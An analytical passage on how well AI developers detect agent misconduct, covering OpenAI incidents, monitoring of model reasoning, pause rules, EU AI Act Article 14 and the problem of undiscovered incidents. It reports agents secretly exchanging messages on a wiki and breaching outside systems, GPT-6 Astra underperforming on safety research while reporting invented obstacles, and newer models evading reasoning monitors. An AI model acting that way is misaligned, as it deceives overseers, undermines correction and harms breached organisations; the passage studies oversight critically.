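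For the German wiki, even the date of discovery is uncertain. OpenAI's agents had been using the site to exchange messages, and its moderators began deleting the pages in June. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI viewed the site. The researchers who traced the visits inferred that OpenAI employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. If so, the company knew months before it acknowledged the incident on 5 September (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). The timing of the visits is good evidence that someone at OpenAI knew, but it doesn't establish who knew or when they found out.

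On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a procedure for disclosing cases of misalignment, with six reports from the previous six months. *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes and broke rules.

### False reports about safety research

A case OpenAI reported in November is closer to the overnight agent that always sends "clean". In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes the company's researchers, who noticed that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, sometimes abandoned working solutions when helping with safety research. It also reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the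 behaviour as misalignment.

The researchers then gave the model matched coding tasks. It met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when they described a task as safety research and about 16% when they described it as capabilities work. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half.

Here the model's reports could directly cause a false belief, because someone who read about a non-existent obstacle would probably blame the task. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly.

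### What developers say they can still detect

OpenAI's main remedy after the Hugging Face attack was to extend its monitoring of written reasoning to the training and testing of its most capable models. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because those agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI made this claim after it had studied the incident and used what it learned to make its monitoring better at finding this type of behaviour.

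The same method may work less well on newer models. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning less reliable for detecting misconduct. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it evades this monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests and is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. thezvi expects monitoring of reasoning to lose most of its value where it matters, but he accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

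OpenAI doesn't claim that it can always know whether a model should be stopped or corrected. Its *How we measure alignment* explains that the company relies on proxies because nobody can test a model in every situation. Models that recognise a test don't always look safer than they are. In one study, models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

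The company has also made pausing the default when staff are unsure. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes of a monitor finding worrying activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to know ¬w to let it continue. This is a substantial improvement, but it limits only the delay after an alarm, so misconduct that no monitor notices can continue indefinitely. If most alarms are false, staff will also have to pause a lot of harmless work or become very quick at ruling out misconduct.

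### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a different standard for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", to understand a system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, and detect and address anomalies. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

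The law requires providers to enable overseers to monitor the system, but unlike the overseer-knowledge requirement, it doesn't require overseers to be right at every moment. An engineer with good tools and training may still miss a breach. Her mistake means the belief version of the overseer-knowledge requirement isn't met, but it doesn't by itself show that the provider has broken the law.

Article 14 is stricter in other respects. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The agent that inverts its reports satisfies the knowledge version of the requirement, but an overseer who hasn't been told how to read those reports could hardly interpret them correctly.

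These duties do not apply yet. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Even then, Article 14 would probably not cover incidents like those at OpenAI, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market.

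### The incidents that nobody finds

Incident records omit incidents that nobody discovered. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because another incident had led it to search old runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company hadn't emailed Services Australia. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents and was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data.

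Average delays calculated from such records are therefore likely to be too short. Suppose a company's agents commit ten breaches. The company discovers four of them after an average of 50 days and never discovers the other six. Its records will show an average delay of 50 days, although the company is still wrong about those six.

The causes in the records are also a biased sample. OpenAI could reconstruct the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches because the evidence was in its logs. If an agent kept a breach out of the logs, investigators would be much less likely to find it. Inattention seems to explain more of the known delays than deception does, but this is weak evidence that deception is rare.

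For the same reason, how much a company's statement that it has found nothing tells us depends on how thoroughly it searched. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

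Two independent searches of the same runs would give a rough estimate of how many breaches both had missed. If one team finds 40 breaches and another finds 30, with 20 in common, the second team has found half of the first team's breaches. If its 30 are also about half of all breaches, there are about 60, and both teams have missed about 10. But the estimate assumes every breach is about equally easy to find. It would leave out any breach an agent had hidden from both teams.
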